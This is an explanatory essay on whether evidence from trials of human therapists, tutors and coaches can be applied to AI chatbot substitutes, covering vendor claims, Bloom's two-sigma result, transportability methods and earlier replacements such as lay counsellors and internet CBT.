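# When evidence about human-delivered therapy, tutoring and coaching applies to AI substitutes

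## Claims for AI products that rest on trials of human providers

In psychotherapy, tutoring and coaching, a trained person helps a client or pupil with a problem or a subject mainly by talking with them, usually more than once. In experiments on all three, people who receive them do better on average than people who don't. Since the arrival of chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and reply in ordinary language), companies have begun to sell software that holds these conversations itself. Such a product is an *AI substitute*, meaning software that delivers an intervention in place of a human provider and not as that provider's tool.

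Trials of human providers are older and more numerous than trials of the software, so sellers cite them. Results from these trials become *borrowed evidence* when someone uses them to support an AI product. The argument is that people who received an intervention from a human improved, the product delivers the same intervention, and so the product's users will improve too. It usually also assumes, without saying so, that they will improve by about as much. Few people dispute the first step. The argument depends almost entirely on what "same" means, which may be only that the software follows the same lesson plans, or that its makers had a particular school of therapy in mind.

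### What the companies cite

The clearest example is Third Space Learning, a company in England that has sold online maths tuition by human tutors since 2013 and now sells Skye, an AI tutor that talks with pupils aloud. Its guide for heads of maths, *AI Tutoring in Schools* (2026), cites "up to five months' additional progress" from one-to-one tutoring, then presents AI as a way to provide such tutoring at a fraction of the cost. Elsewhere the company cites the same figure alongside the price of a human tutor and promises "comparable student support at a lower cost".

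The five-month figure comes from a review by the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds and summarises school trials. *One to one tuition* defines tuition as intensive individual support from "a teacher, teaching assistant or other adult". It draws on 123 studies and was last updated in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Five months is the average gain over all subjects. For maths, the only subject Skye teaches, the EEF puts the gain at two months, against six for literacy. The company's guide says the EEF rates tutoring as high impact for relatively low cost, but the EEF's own label is "moderate impact for moderate cost based on moderate evidence". The EEF marked the evidence down partly because many of the evaluations were not independent, and evaluators with ties to a provider tend to report larger effects. The EEF adds that studies involving digital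 technology show broadly similar effects, which supports the company's claim a little, but by the EEF's definition an adult still gives the tuition.

Third Space Learning's product page for Skye also cites the progress that pupils made in a fourteen-week trial of weekly tutoring "using the same programme of lessons Skye delivers". This looks like a trial from the company's years of human tutoring, described further below. The lessons may well be the same, but an AI now teaches them instead of a person. The company acknowledges this gap in *What Is The Current Evidence Into AI Tutoring*, where it calls the evidence for one-to-one tutoring "settled" and the evidence for AI tutoring not.

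Makers of therapy chatbots rely more loosely on trials of human providers. When the New York company Slingshot launched its chatbot Ash, Thomas Insel, an adviser to the company and a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, described it as "trained to deliver high-quality, evidence-based therapy" (HLTH, 25 July 2025). His statement cites no trial, but therapies have mostly earned the label "evidence-based" in trials where therapists delivered them, so using the label implicitly relies on those trials. A smaller vendor, Aitherapy, makes the link explicit, saying that its product "is built on CBT" (cognitive behavioural therapy) and that CBT is among the most effective treatments for depression and anxiety. It also tells customers that the product does not replace a licensed therapist.

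Such double messages are common. Frederic Reamer, a social work scholar who has written a book on AI in behavioural health, told ClearHealthCosts in 2026 that most of these companies avoid saying they deliver therapy and instead speak of "support" or something similar. He guesses that they do so on legal advice. Slingshot has its own study, in which about 300 users reported less depression and anxiety, but it had no control group.

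Marlee, which sells an AI coaching app, cites "a reported 700% return on investment" for coaching and then describes the drawbacks of human coaches, such as having to find an hour when both parties are free. The figure probably comes from a survey in which PricewaterhouseCoopers and the Association Resource Center reported an average return of seven times the cost of employing a coach. The International Coaching Federation, a professional body for coaches, still quotes that survey. It was not a trial, so the figure would be weak evidence even for a human coach.

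### What a randomized trial measures

Suppose 200 pupils sign up for maths tutoring and a school has places for 100. In a *randomized trial*, a lottery decides who gets a place. The other 100, the *control group*, carry on with their ordinary lessons. Because the groups were chosen by chance, they should start out roughly alike in ability and keenness. The tutored pupils would therefore probably have learned about as much without tutoring as the control group learns over the term.

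At the end, the tutored group averages 104.5 points on a test and the control group 100. Scores on this test have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points, so about two-thirds of pupils score within 15 points of the average. The *effect size* is the gap between the two averages measured in SDs, here 4.5 divided by 15, or 0.3 SD. A different lottery would have given a somewhat different gap, so researchers attach a *confidence interval*, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. With 100 pupils in each group, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.58 SD, so researchers can hardly distinguish a trivial benefit from a very large one with a trial of this size.

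Now suppose that only 60 of the 100 ever turned up. The 0.3 SD counts all 100, because it compares the groups as the lottery made them. This is the *intention-to-treat effect*, the effect of being assigned to tutoring whether or not the pupil uses it. If tutoring did nothing for the 40 who stayed away, the 60 who came must have gained 7.5 points on average, or 0.5 SD. A seller would rather quote the 0.5. A head teacher who pays for 100 places gets the 0.3. (Comparing the 60 directly with the whole control group would be worse still, since pupils who turn up are probably keener to begin with.)

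*Affordable Maths Tuition*, an Education Endowment Foundation report, describes a trial of Third Space Learning's human tutors in 64 schools, with 600 Year 6 pupils aged ten and eleven. The trial randomly assigned some schools to receive a weekly online session with a maths graduate in India or Sri Lanka for 27 weeks in 2014–15, while the rest carried on as usual. The evaluators found no evidence that the tutoring improved results in the national maths test. They had designed the trial to detect gains of four months or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Five control schools had also arranged their own face-to-face one-to-one tutoring.

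Teachers liked the tutoring. Third Space Learning's own account, *EEF Trial On Affordable Online Maths Tuition* (2017), reports that staff at 15 of the 19 schools that answered an in-depth survey thought their pupils had improved beyond the usual expectations. They may have been right, but pupils in the control schools did about as well, which teachers in the tutored schools could not see. The company responds that it was then a very young business using glitchy rented software, and that pupils in a later trial made seven months' progress in fourteen weeks. It calls this "double progress", but that compares the pupils' progress only with the time elapsed, and the company's account mentions no control group.

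So the EEF's average was a poor guide to this service's effect even when people still did the tutoring. Replacing them with software could reduce the effect further.

### Bloom's two sigma

The most famous figure for tutoring is much larger. In his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem", Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, claimed that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations (*sigma* is the symbol for one). That is enough to lift an average student to the 98th percentile. The "problem" was that no school system could afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom asked researchers to find something cheaper that worked nearly as well.

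For *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), Paul von Hippel, a policy researcher at the University of Texas, went back to the underlying studies. Essentially all of the support for the figure came from the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils in the 4th, 5th and 8th grades to three weeks of ordinary whole-class teaching, *mastery learning* (whole-class teaching with added quizzes, feedback and retesting) or tutoring. The younger children learned probability and the older ones cartography. On the final test, the tutored pupils did beat those given ordinary whole-class teaching by about two SD.

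Unlike the whole-class pupils, the tutored pupils also got corrective feedback and then a second quiz with new questions if they scored below 80 per cent on a unit quiz (90 per cent in Burke's version). Burke estimated that this added about an hour of instruction a week. The effect of the extra quizzes and feedback can be estimated from the mastery-learning group, which had them but no tutor and finished about 1.1 SD ahead of the whole-class group. That leaves roughly 0.9 SD for tutoring, including any effect of the tutors' special training, which the design could not separate out.

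Even 0.9 is high, largely because of how the pupils were tested. Anania and Burke chose topics that were new to the pupils and tested exactly those topics. In a 1982 review by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik, tutoring effects averaged 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 SD on broad standardized ones. Only one of the 65 studies in that review reached two sigma. Bloom's pupils also had tutoring instead of class, whereas most programmes offer it as a supplement.

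People kept citing Bloom's two-sigma figure despite all this. In 2001 Albert Corbett of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that "cognitive tutors", an earlier kind of teaching software, were solving the two sigma problem. In 2023 Sal Khan, founder of the online education nonprofit Khan Academy, used Bloom's graph in a TED talk that introduced his AI tutor, Khanmigo. The graph was a hand-drawn illustration that Bloom had not fitted to any data. Khan Academy's page about the talk, *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk*, credits the two-SD gain to one-to-one tutoring and does not mention mastery learning. Khan has since written, in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, that the first version did not change learning as much as many had hoped. The founder of Bloomy, an AI tutoring start-up with a page at the investor Y Combinator, still writes that Bloom's result "always felt obviously true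 to me".

About half of Bloom's two-sigma effect came from quizzes, feedback and retesting, which need no tutor and which software handles well. A company would therefore have better grounds for citing Bloom on mastery learning than on tutoring, although it could claim only about half the effect and would still have to account for how narrow the test was.

### More realistic benchmarks

A widely cited estimate of the effect of psychotherapy on depression is somewhat above 0.7 SD, measured mostly against waiting lists or usual care. Erik de Haan and Viktor Nilsson (2023) estimated the effect of workplace coaching at 0.59 SD, using randomized trials that mostly compared it with no coaching. Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled randomized trials that mainly compared tutoring with ordinary schooling. The 2020 version of their review estimated an effect of 0.37 SD, and none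 of its 96 studies reached 2 SD. The 2024 version estimated about 0.3 SD.

These results should not be used to rank the interventions. Changing a score on a symptom questionnaire is different from changing one on a school maths test, and it is easier to show a benefit over people on a waiting list than over pupils who have a maths teacher five days a week.

Results also vary widely around the averages. Von Hippel describes in Education Next the private tutoring that four large American school districts bought for disadvantaged pupils between 2008 and 2012. Pupils got about half an hour a week, often in groups, and benefited only in Chicago, by 0.06 SD. Some of Chicago's most disadvantaged high schools later brought in Saga Education, whose tutors had 100 hours of training and met two pupils at a time for 45 minutes a day. Maths scores rose by 0.16 to 0.37 SD. Both programmes were human tutoring,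 so a company that cites evidence from human tutoring has to decide which of them its product resembles.

### From human tutors to AI only

"AI tutoring" covers an equally wide range of models. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 paper from Stanford University's National Student Support Accelerator, sorts them by "relational intensity", the depth and consistency of the human connection between student and tutor, and rates the evidence at each of four levels.

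| Model | Who works with the student | Stanford rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In-person or remote tutoring | A human tutor | Robust; highly effective |
| Human tutoring with AI support | A human tutor, with AI helping behind the scenes | Emerging; potentially as effective as human tutoring or more so |
| AI tutoring with human support | The AI, while a human tutor oversees and steps in when prompted | Emerging; results depend on implementation |
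| AI-only tutoring | The AI alone | Emerging; effectiveness unknown |

Claims for AI products usually take evidence from the top row of the table and apply it to products near the bottom. The EEF's estimate of five months' progress, Bloom's two-sigma result and the Nickow review all concern human tutors. Third Space Learning's AI tutor, Skye, does the teaching itself. The company recommends only that schools keep an adult on hand, and in some of its suggested arrangements that adult can be any member of staff. This is less human involvement than the third row describes.

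Applying results from AI-assisted human tutors to AI tutors is a smaller extrapolation than applying results from human tutors alone, so it is easier to miss. The Stanford paper cites a system that gives tutors suggestions during live sessions. Students whose tutors used it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and nine points more likely if their tutor was lower-rated. This is good evidence for AI as a tool for tutors, but it doesn't show how well AI works without a human tutor.

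Human contact may matter less in some settings than the order of the rows implies. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) quotes Matthew Kraft, an education economist at Brown University who had no part in the Stanford brief. He thinks sustained relationships help, but he points out that personalized learning can succeed without them, and that structured adaptive software has shown promise where schools manage it well. The brief likewise argues that an AI tutor can "inherit" the evidence on the amount of tutoring, but only if schools schedule, supervise and protect its sessions on the same terms as a human tutor's. It advises buyers to take the features that make human tutoring work and ask which of them a product reproduces, which it changes and which it drops.

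## The conditions for an effect to carry over

Imagine that the same pupils could live through the same term three times, once with a human tutor, once with an AI tutor and once with no tutor, and sit the same test each time. Call their average scores H, A and N. A school that is thinking of buying the AI wants to know A − N. Researchers who run a trial of human tutors estimate H − N. Simple arithmetic connects the two:

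A − N = (H − N) + (A − H)

The effect of the AI is the effect of the human tutor plus the *provider difference*, which is how much better or worse pupils do with the AI than with the human. This holds whatever the scores are, because the score of pupils taught by the human cancels out.

A trial of human tutors doesn't test the AI, so it provides no estimate of the AI's effect, A. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence for an AI product is assuming a value for the provider difference (the AI's effect minus the human's), usually zero. Suppose the human effect is 0.30 SD and the provider difference is −0.10 SD. The AI's effect is then 0.20 SD, and its *retention ratio* (the AI's effect divided by the human provider's, both measured against the same control condition) is 67 per cent. If the provider difference is instead −0.30 SD, the AI has no effect. The human trial's results would be the same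 in both cases.

A larger trial of human tutoring would measure its effect more precisely, but would leave the difference between human and AI tutors' effects as unknown as before. With 10,000 pupils in each group instead of 100, the confidence interval around an effect of 0.30 SD would shrink to about 0.27 to 0.33 SD.

A trial that compares the AI directly with human providers does help. Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure*, apply the same arithmetic to two drug trials in psoriasis, a skin disease. PHOENIX 1 compared the drug ustekinumab with a placebo, and ACCEPT compared ustekinumab with another drug, etanercept. Neither trial compared etanercept with a placebo, but researchers can estimate that effect by combining the two results, because both trials included ustekinumab. They must assume that similar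 patients would respond to the drugs by the same amount in either trial, that ustekinumab was in effect the same treatment in both, and that taking part in a trial, with its regular contact with the research team, had no effect of its own.

In the tutoring case, both trials share human tutoring as a treatment, so the tutors would have to be about equally good in both. Otherwise, a company could show that its AI matches poorly trained tutors in one trial, then claim the effect that excellent tutors had in another.

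### Versions of a treatment

Anyone who refers to "the effect of tutoring" assumes that tutoring is a single treatment. Statisticians define a treatment's effect on a person as the difference between two *potential outcomes*, the outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it. This definition works only if each person has a single outcome with the treatment. If that outcome depends on who gives the treatment or how, there are several *treatment versions* and several effects.

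The *consistency* assumption is that the outcome researchers observe in a treated person is that person's potential outcome under treatment. It usually also includes the assumption that different versions of the treatment would produce the same outcome. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, a methods paper, explains that the specific equipment, clinician or workflow should not change the patient's outcome, but an AI substitute changes all three.

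*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) gives the example of surgery, where different surgeons are different versions of the same operation. If every patient would fare equally well with any of the surgeons, researchers can ignore which surgeon operated. This may hold for one outcome but not another. For instance, a tutor's warmth might have no effect on a pupil's quiz score but a large effect on whether the pupil comes back for the next session.

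A trial can still be useful when outcomes depend on which version of a treatment people receive. A patient who can't choose a surgeon wants to know the average result over the surgeons who might operate. Similarly, a trial with fifty tutors gives a school a usable average if the school will get its tutors from the same pool. That average doesn't cover an AI tutor, which isn't in the pool. To estimate the average outcome under a particular version, VanderWeele and Hernan average the outcomes of the people who received it within each set of characteristics, then weight those averages by how common each set is in the population. In a human-only trial, nobody received the AI version, so there are no outcomes to average.

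Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, disputes part of this account. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* (2010), he argues that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and holds even when versions of a treatment have different side effects. The dispute changes little about how to apply evidence from human-delivered services to AI substitutes, because anyone who accepts his argument still has to decide whether a person and a program have the same effect.

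A further complication is that the client helps to shape a talking treatment. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical study that randomly assigns people to a chatbot set up to be rude. A therapist assigned to it steers the chatbot towards civility, while an internet troll answers with an insult and the exchange escalates. Their conversations differ greatly because of who they are, even though both had the same assignment. So random assignment shows the effect of being given that chatbot but not, without further assumptions, the effect of a rude conversation.

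A company can give its AI the same lesson plans or therapy manual that human providers use. This fixes only part of what the provider does, and clients may still behave differently with an AI. For example, a pupil might admit confusion to a machine that they would hide from a human tutor, or click through questions that they would work hard on for a human. Two interventions with the same plan can therefore differ in what pupils experience.

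### Changing the people and changing the provider

Researchers have good methods for the related problem of applying a trial's results to different people, which Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call *transportability*. In their opening example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, they can multiply the Los Angeles effect for each age group by that group's share of New York's population and add up the results.

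Suppose a tutoring programme raises scores by 0.40 SD among pupils who are behind and by 0.20 SD among the rest. A trial with equal numbers of each would find an average effect of 0.30 SD. A school where 80 per cent of pupils are behind should expect 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.36 SD.

The method depends on choosing the right characteristics. If age shapes people's response but researchers recorded language skills instead, the comparison could fail. New Yorkers might acquire those skills earlier, so a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skills would differ in age and therefore in their response. The populations also have to overlap in the chosen characteristics. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, applied the results of a chemotherapy trial that enrolled women with breast cancer between 2002 and 2010 to women diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. The two groups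 differed so much in age and tumour type that weighting could only partly balance the other characteristics.

For an effect to carry over, the treatment must be identical in both settings, as the drugs were, and taking part in the study must not itself affect the outcome. Webster-Clark and colleagues call this condition *external consistency*. An AI substitute fails it unless someone can show that the change of provider makes no difference.

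Reweighting a trial of human tutors cannot estimate the effect of an AI tutor, because every weight multiplies the score of a pupil whom a human taught. A seller can reweight the trial until its participants match the app's users perfectly in age, attainment and family income, but this only gives a better estimate of what human tutors would do for those users. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariates, such as a patient's genes, which reweighting can adjust for, from versions of the treatment, such as the surgeon's skill.

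Pearl and Bareinboim describe one way to carry an effect over from one setting to another. They draw a diagram of causes and mark each place where the two settings might differ. If the only mark is on something that researchers have measured, such as age, reweighting is enough. If the mark is on the process that produces the outcome, then in the simplest case researchers have to estimate the effect entirely from data collected in the new setting. Cases where the treatment works through a measurable intermediate step fall between these two.

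Suppose that tutoring raises scores only by getting pupils to solve more problems with feedback. Researchers could then count the problems that pupils solve with the AI, and use the human trial to convert that count into points. But if human tutors also make pupils want to do well, the conversion will be wrong. So researchers can in theory predict the effect of one treatment version from another, but they need to know how the treatment works, which they don't need to know when reweighting for age.

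In *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026) advise researchers not to do a transportability analysis when they can't reasonably meet its key assumptions. They suggest instead describing the differences between the study and target settings openly, asking experts how much those differences matter, or collecting new data in the target setting.

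### Whether an AI session counts as tutoring

A company might argue that its AI product is tutoring, so evidence about tutoring applies to it directly. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), a standard textbook on experiments, would treat this as a claim about *construct validity*, or whether a general label correctly represents the particular things that researchers did and measured. The textbook treats extrapolation as a matter of *external validity*. Susan Athey and Guido Imbens quote its definition in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) as how far a causal relationship "holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments, and outcomes". This definition covers changes in the treatment, such as replacing a human tutor with an AI, as well as changes in the people treated.

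Whether AI counts as tutoring depends on the definition. The Education Endowment Foundation's definition requires an adult, which excludes AI, but a definition based on lesson content would include it. The choice of definition doesn't change any pupil's score, so a company that calls its software tutoring is still extrapolating from studies of human tutors. A broader definition also makes the evidence less informative about any one product, because the average effect would combine, for example, graduates in a classroom, volunteers on the telephone and software on a tablet.

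Methodologists have long disagreed about how much this should count against a well-run trial. Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley wrote in 1963 that internal validity, meaning that the treatment caused the difference in the study, is indispensable, while the question of external validity can never be completely answered. According to the teaching page *Threats to validity of Research Design*, the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach rejected giving internal validity priority in 1982. He was concerned with treatments that people expect to be relevant in a broader context.

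Buyers of AI products have reason to side with Cronbach, since even a flawless trial of human tutors doesn't show whether an AI product works. But Campbell and Stanley's point still matters. Slingshot's study of Ash tested the relevant product, but it had no control group, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the improvement.

### Adding up the components

One way to estimate the provider difference is to split the human effect into components and ask how much of each the AI delivers. In the simplest version, the AI's effect is a weighted sum of the components' effects when a human delivers them in full, where each weight is the share of that component the AI delivers.

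In a hypothetical example, human tutoring raises scores by 0.30 SD through structured practice, feedback and accountability (pupils know someone will notice if they skip the work). The AI tutor provides all of the practice, half of the useful feedback and no accountability.

| Component | Effect with a human tutor | Share the AI delivers | Effect with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured practice | 0.10 SD | 100% | 0.10 SD |
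| Feedback | 0.12 SD | 50% | 0.06 SD |
| Accountability | 0.08 SD | 0% | 0.00 SD |
| Total | 0.30 SD | | 0.16 SD |

The retention ratio is 0.16 divided by 0.30, or 53 per cent. If pupils attend only half as many sessions without accountability, and the benefit falls in proportion, the effect drops to 0.08 SD and the ratio to 27 per cent. Although accountability was the smallest of the three components, losing it would then remove 0.08 SD directly and halve the remaining benefit.

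Under the same model, an AI can do better than people. A tutor with several pupils can't comment on every line of working, but software can. If the AI's feedback had twice the effect of the human's, with full practice and still no accountability, the total would be 0.10 + 0.24, or 0.34 SD, a retention ratio of 113 per cent. Halving attendance would reduce the ratio to 57 per cent. However, doubling the amount of feedback would probably not double its effect, because pupils can take in only a limited amount.

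In practice, nobody can fill in the column of human effects from trials of whole programmes. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) shows why with an example in which two features of a place each add something to a treatment's effect. Researchers have run one trial with neither feature and one with both, so they know only the sum of the two contributions. They can predict the effect in a place with twice as much of both features, but not in a place with only one.

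This applies to tutoring if we split the 0.30 SD effect into content and human contact. Pupils in ordinary trials get both or neither, so an AI that supplies only the content could have an effect of 0.30 SD, zero, or less than zero if content without contact puts pupils off. The range narrows if we assume that neither part can change scores by more than 0.20 SD in either direction. Content must then contribute at least 0.10 SD, so the AI's effect lies between 0.10 and 0.20 SD.

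More pupils per trial would make the estimate of tutoring's total effect more precise but would not separate the effects of its components. The main application in Boyarsky and colleagues has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its microcredit experiments in six countries yield at most five independent comparisons, too few to separate the effects of nine terms describing the lending environment. Separating the effects of tutoring's components requires factorial trials, which vary the components one at a time or in combination.

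Adding up the components' effects also assumes that the components work independently, and often they won't. The fall in attendance above already breaks this assumption, because it shrinks every component's effect at once. For example, practice and accountability might each have an effect of 0.05 SD alone but 0.30 SD together, because pupils practise seriously only when someone checks. An AI that keeps the practice but loses the checking would then keep 0.05 SD, a sixth of the effect. If each instead had an effect of 0.25 SD alone and 0.30 SD together, because they largely do the same job, the same AI would keep five-sixths. A trial comparing the full package with nothing would give 0.30 SD in both cases.

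Statisticians sometimes use the *effect hierarchy principle*, the rule of thumb that direct effects are more likely to matter than interactions between them. Boyarsky and colleagues turn it into an adjustable restriction. At one setting there are no interactions, and at a looser one no interaction may be larger than any direct effect. The looser setting would rule out the case of the pupils who practise only when someone checks (an interaction of 0.20 SD against direct effects of 0.05) but permit the case of the components that do the same job. That is a strong assumption about teaching, where the first case is at least as plausible as the second. Pearl and Bareinboim also note that analysts can justify more transfers if they assume that causes don't interact, though those extra transfers then depend on that assumption being correct.

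### Whether to presume that the effect carries over

Sellers of AI tutors have a reasonable case for presuming that the effect of human tutoring carries over to their products. A product that teaches the same lessons keeps the part of tutoring we would most expect to improve maths test scores. Software can also deliver those lessons more consistently than a changing staff of tutors, some of whom are tired or not very good, and the average from human trials includes poor tutors as well as excellent ones. Software is also available late at night, when students may be struggling with homework.

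Critics who object to applying this evidence to an AI should say which difference matters and roughly how much. Pointing out that an AI is different isn't enough, because every use of a trial involves some difference. Even a school that hires new human tutors assumes that they are like the ones in the trial. If only identical treatments counted, no tutoring trial would apply to anyone. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer listing threats to stating the assumptions that would permit a transfer, because threats are "safer to cite".

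The comparison with new human tutors is somewhat unfair to the critics, because new tutors usually resemble the ones in the trial, and researchers can check how much results vary from tutor to tutor. An AI lies outside that range, so the variation among tutors doesn't indicate how well it would do. The argument from content has a similar gap, since trials of whole programmes don't measure how much of the effect comes from the content. Availability helps only pupils who log on, and consistency is an advantage only if the standard is good.

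An effect estimate taken from human tutoring is also unreliable when the tutor is still human, as the trial of Third Space Learning's human tutors showed. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* that a treatment's effect can vary between runs of a study even for the same people.

The human evidence shows that pupils or patients with this sort of difficulty can improve with this sort of help, which is a good reason to build an AI version and test it. It doesn't justify quoting the human effect size as the product's own, because that assumes the AI is exactly as effective as a human provider, and the human trials contain no evidence about the difference between them. People who must decide before a direct comparison exists can start from a better guess by looking at how much of the effect remained when lay counsellors, internet courses and earlier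 teaching software replaced professionals.

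## Earlier replacements of professionals: lay counsellors, internet courses and tutoring software

Health services and schools used substitutes for professionals long before software could hold a conversation. Some trained people with no background in mental health to deliver therapy. Others turned the therapy into an online course, or gave pupils software that checked their working as they went. These substitutes can help us guess an AI's effect because they removed different parts of what a professional provides. A lay counsellor is still a person but lacks a clinician's expertise, while a client who takes an online course alone gets expert-written material but no contact with anyone.

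### Lay counsellors

Singla, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression*, randomly assigned 1,230 pregnant women and new mothers in the United States and Canada to therapy from a specialist or a non-specialist. The specialists had delivered psychotherapy for at least five years. The non-specialists had no mental health degree or experience delivering therapy, but received training and structured supervision. Both specialists and non-specialists delivered behavioural activation, a short therapy in which depressed people plan and carry out activities that matter to them.

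Participants started at about 15.8 on a 30-point depression scale. Three months later, those treated by non-specialists averaged 9.27 and those treated by specialists averaged 8.91. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the non-specialists' disadvantage was 0.86 points, just below the 0.89 the researchers had set beforehand as the largest acceptable loss. Before treatment, 61% of participants had said they would prefer a specialist and 2% a non-specialist.

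The trial had no untreated control group, so it gives no retention ratio. If similar women would have averaged 12 points without therapy, the non-specialists kept 88 per cent of the specialists' effect. If the untreated average would have been 10, because many women recovered anyway, the figure is 67 per cent.

A smaller trial, reported in *Effect of Telehealth Treatment by Lay Counselors vs by Clinicians* (Choi, Marti and colleagues, 2020), did include a control group. Its participants were 277 depressed people in Texas, mostly older and poor, who could not leave home without help. Two lay counsellors with 50 hours of classroom training delivered behavioural activation by video. Two licensed clinicians delivered problem-solving therapy by video, and research assistants made friendly telephone calls to the control group. Compared with the calls, the lay counsellors reduced depression by 0.62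 SD and the clinicians by 1.00 SD, a retention ratio of 62 per cent. The gap between them was uncertain, so the ratio could be anywhere from 36 to 89 per cent if we take the clinicians' effect as exactly 1.00.

On disability the two groups did equally well (0.43 and 0.42 SD), so the ratio depends on the outcome as well as the provider. The groups also received different therapies, and only two people delivered each one, so one unusually good clinician could have produced much of the gap. This makes the trial weaker evidence on lay delivery than Singla's, where 67 providers all used the same therapy.

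Software can supply some of the expertise that lay helpers lack. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* (Rahman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in rural Pakistan of an app whose animated characters deliver most of the CBT. A local mother with no healthcare experience sits with the client and concentrates on empathy and support. The comparison group received an established World Health Organization programme from trained health workers. Three months after giving birth, 92.3 per cent of women in the app group no longer had depression, compared with 83.5 per cent in the comparison group. By six months the difference had shrunk to about what chance could produce. Using software to deliver the technique did no visible harm in this trial, but every client also had a peer with her, so the trial did not test the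 app alone.

### Internet courses with a guide

In guided internet CBT, clients work through lessons and exercises on their own, and a therapist spends a few minutes a week asking about progress and commenting on completed work. *Computer Therapy for the Anxiety and Depressive Disorders*, a 2010 meta-analysis, included five trials, with 567 patients, that compared computer versions with face-to-face therapy. The computer versions used 35 to 79 per cent less therapist time, and their outcomes were 0.09 SD better, a difference that could easily be chance. A 2014 review, *Internet-Delivered Psychological Treatments for Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, cautioned that few trials had compared the two directly, and that most of those were poorly designed to show that the internet version was no worse.

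Later evidence supported the same conclusion as the early trials. *Psychological Treatment of Depression in Primary Care* describes an analysis of 155 trials of CBT for depression that found no significant difference between individual, group, telephone and guided self-help formats. But an analysis can also miss a real difference because the data are too noisy.

The most recent trial in ordinary services, *Guided internet-based treatment for anxiety and depression in Norwegian primary care* (Knapstad and Smith, 2026), compared a guided course with a public service's usual treatment, which was mostly individual face-to-face therapy. Among 390 adults, the guided group did worse by 0.11 SD on depression and 0.19 SD on anxiety after six months. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals extended past 0.30 SD, the largest disadvantage the researchers had set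 as acceptable. Therapists spent an average of 144 minutes per client on the guided course and 266 on usual treatment.

An earlier trial of the same Norwegian service lets us estimate roughly how much of the service's effect the guided course retains. In that trial, 58.8 per cent of the service's clients reliably recovered, against 31.9 per cent of people who got ordinary primary care, which Knapstad and Smith express as an effect of 0.6 SD. In the new trial, the guided course was 0.04 SD worse on reliable recovery. If the service is still as effective as it was, the course retains about 93 per cent of its effect. The interval around the 0.04 gives a range of 40 to 148 per cent, without counting the uncertainty in the older trial.

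These results also come from people who were willing to try the format. Of the 674 eligible people who stayed out of the Norwegian trial, 362 did so because they did not want a guided internet course. Results may also differ by condition. In *Effect of Internet-Based vs Face-to-Face Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Lundström, Flygare and colleagues (2022) treated 120 adults with obsessive-compulsive disorder and could not establish that internet CBT, with or without a guide, was as good as face-to-face CBT.

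### Internet courses without a guide

Removing the guide tests the value of human contact more directly, because the lessons can stay the same. *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and Sanz, 2021) is a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons of treatments with indirect ones through shared control groups. It used individual patients' records, so it could test who benefits from a guide as well as whether people benefit on average.

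The effects were roughly 0.8 SD with a guide and 0.6 without when compared with waiting lists, and roughly 0.4 and 0.2 when compared with usual care. The guide added about 0.2 SD in both cases, but the retention ratio was 75 per cent against waiting lists and 50 per cent against usual care. A company could therefore make the same product look like a better replacement for people by choosing a waiting list as its control. According to *Culturally Adapted Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Hong Kong People*, which summarises the analysis, the guide's advantage was present at the end of treatment but not six or twelve months later.

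A larger analysis by Terhorst, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), *Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects in Internet- and Mobile-Based Interventions for Depression*, pooled 102 trials and found a smaller gap, with effects of 0.62 SD for interventions with human guidance and 0.57 SD for those without. The unguided effect was therefore 92 per cent of the guided one, but its interval ran from 0.24 to 0.91 SD, and the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways. Another meta-analysis, *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, estimated an unguided effect on depression of only 0.31 SD. This fell to 0.22 SD after the analysts dropped studies at high risk of bias and adjusted for studies that were probably never published. I would not put much weight on the 92 per cent figure when estimates of the unguided effect differ this much.

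Some people also need a guide more than the average suggests, and others less. In Karyotaki's analysis, this depended most on how depressed they were at the start. *The Contribution of “Individual Participant Data” Meta-Analyses of Psychotherapies for Depression* reports that guided and unguided courses did not differ significantly for people with mild depression. Terhorst and colleagues likewise found that guidance added more as initial severity rose.

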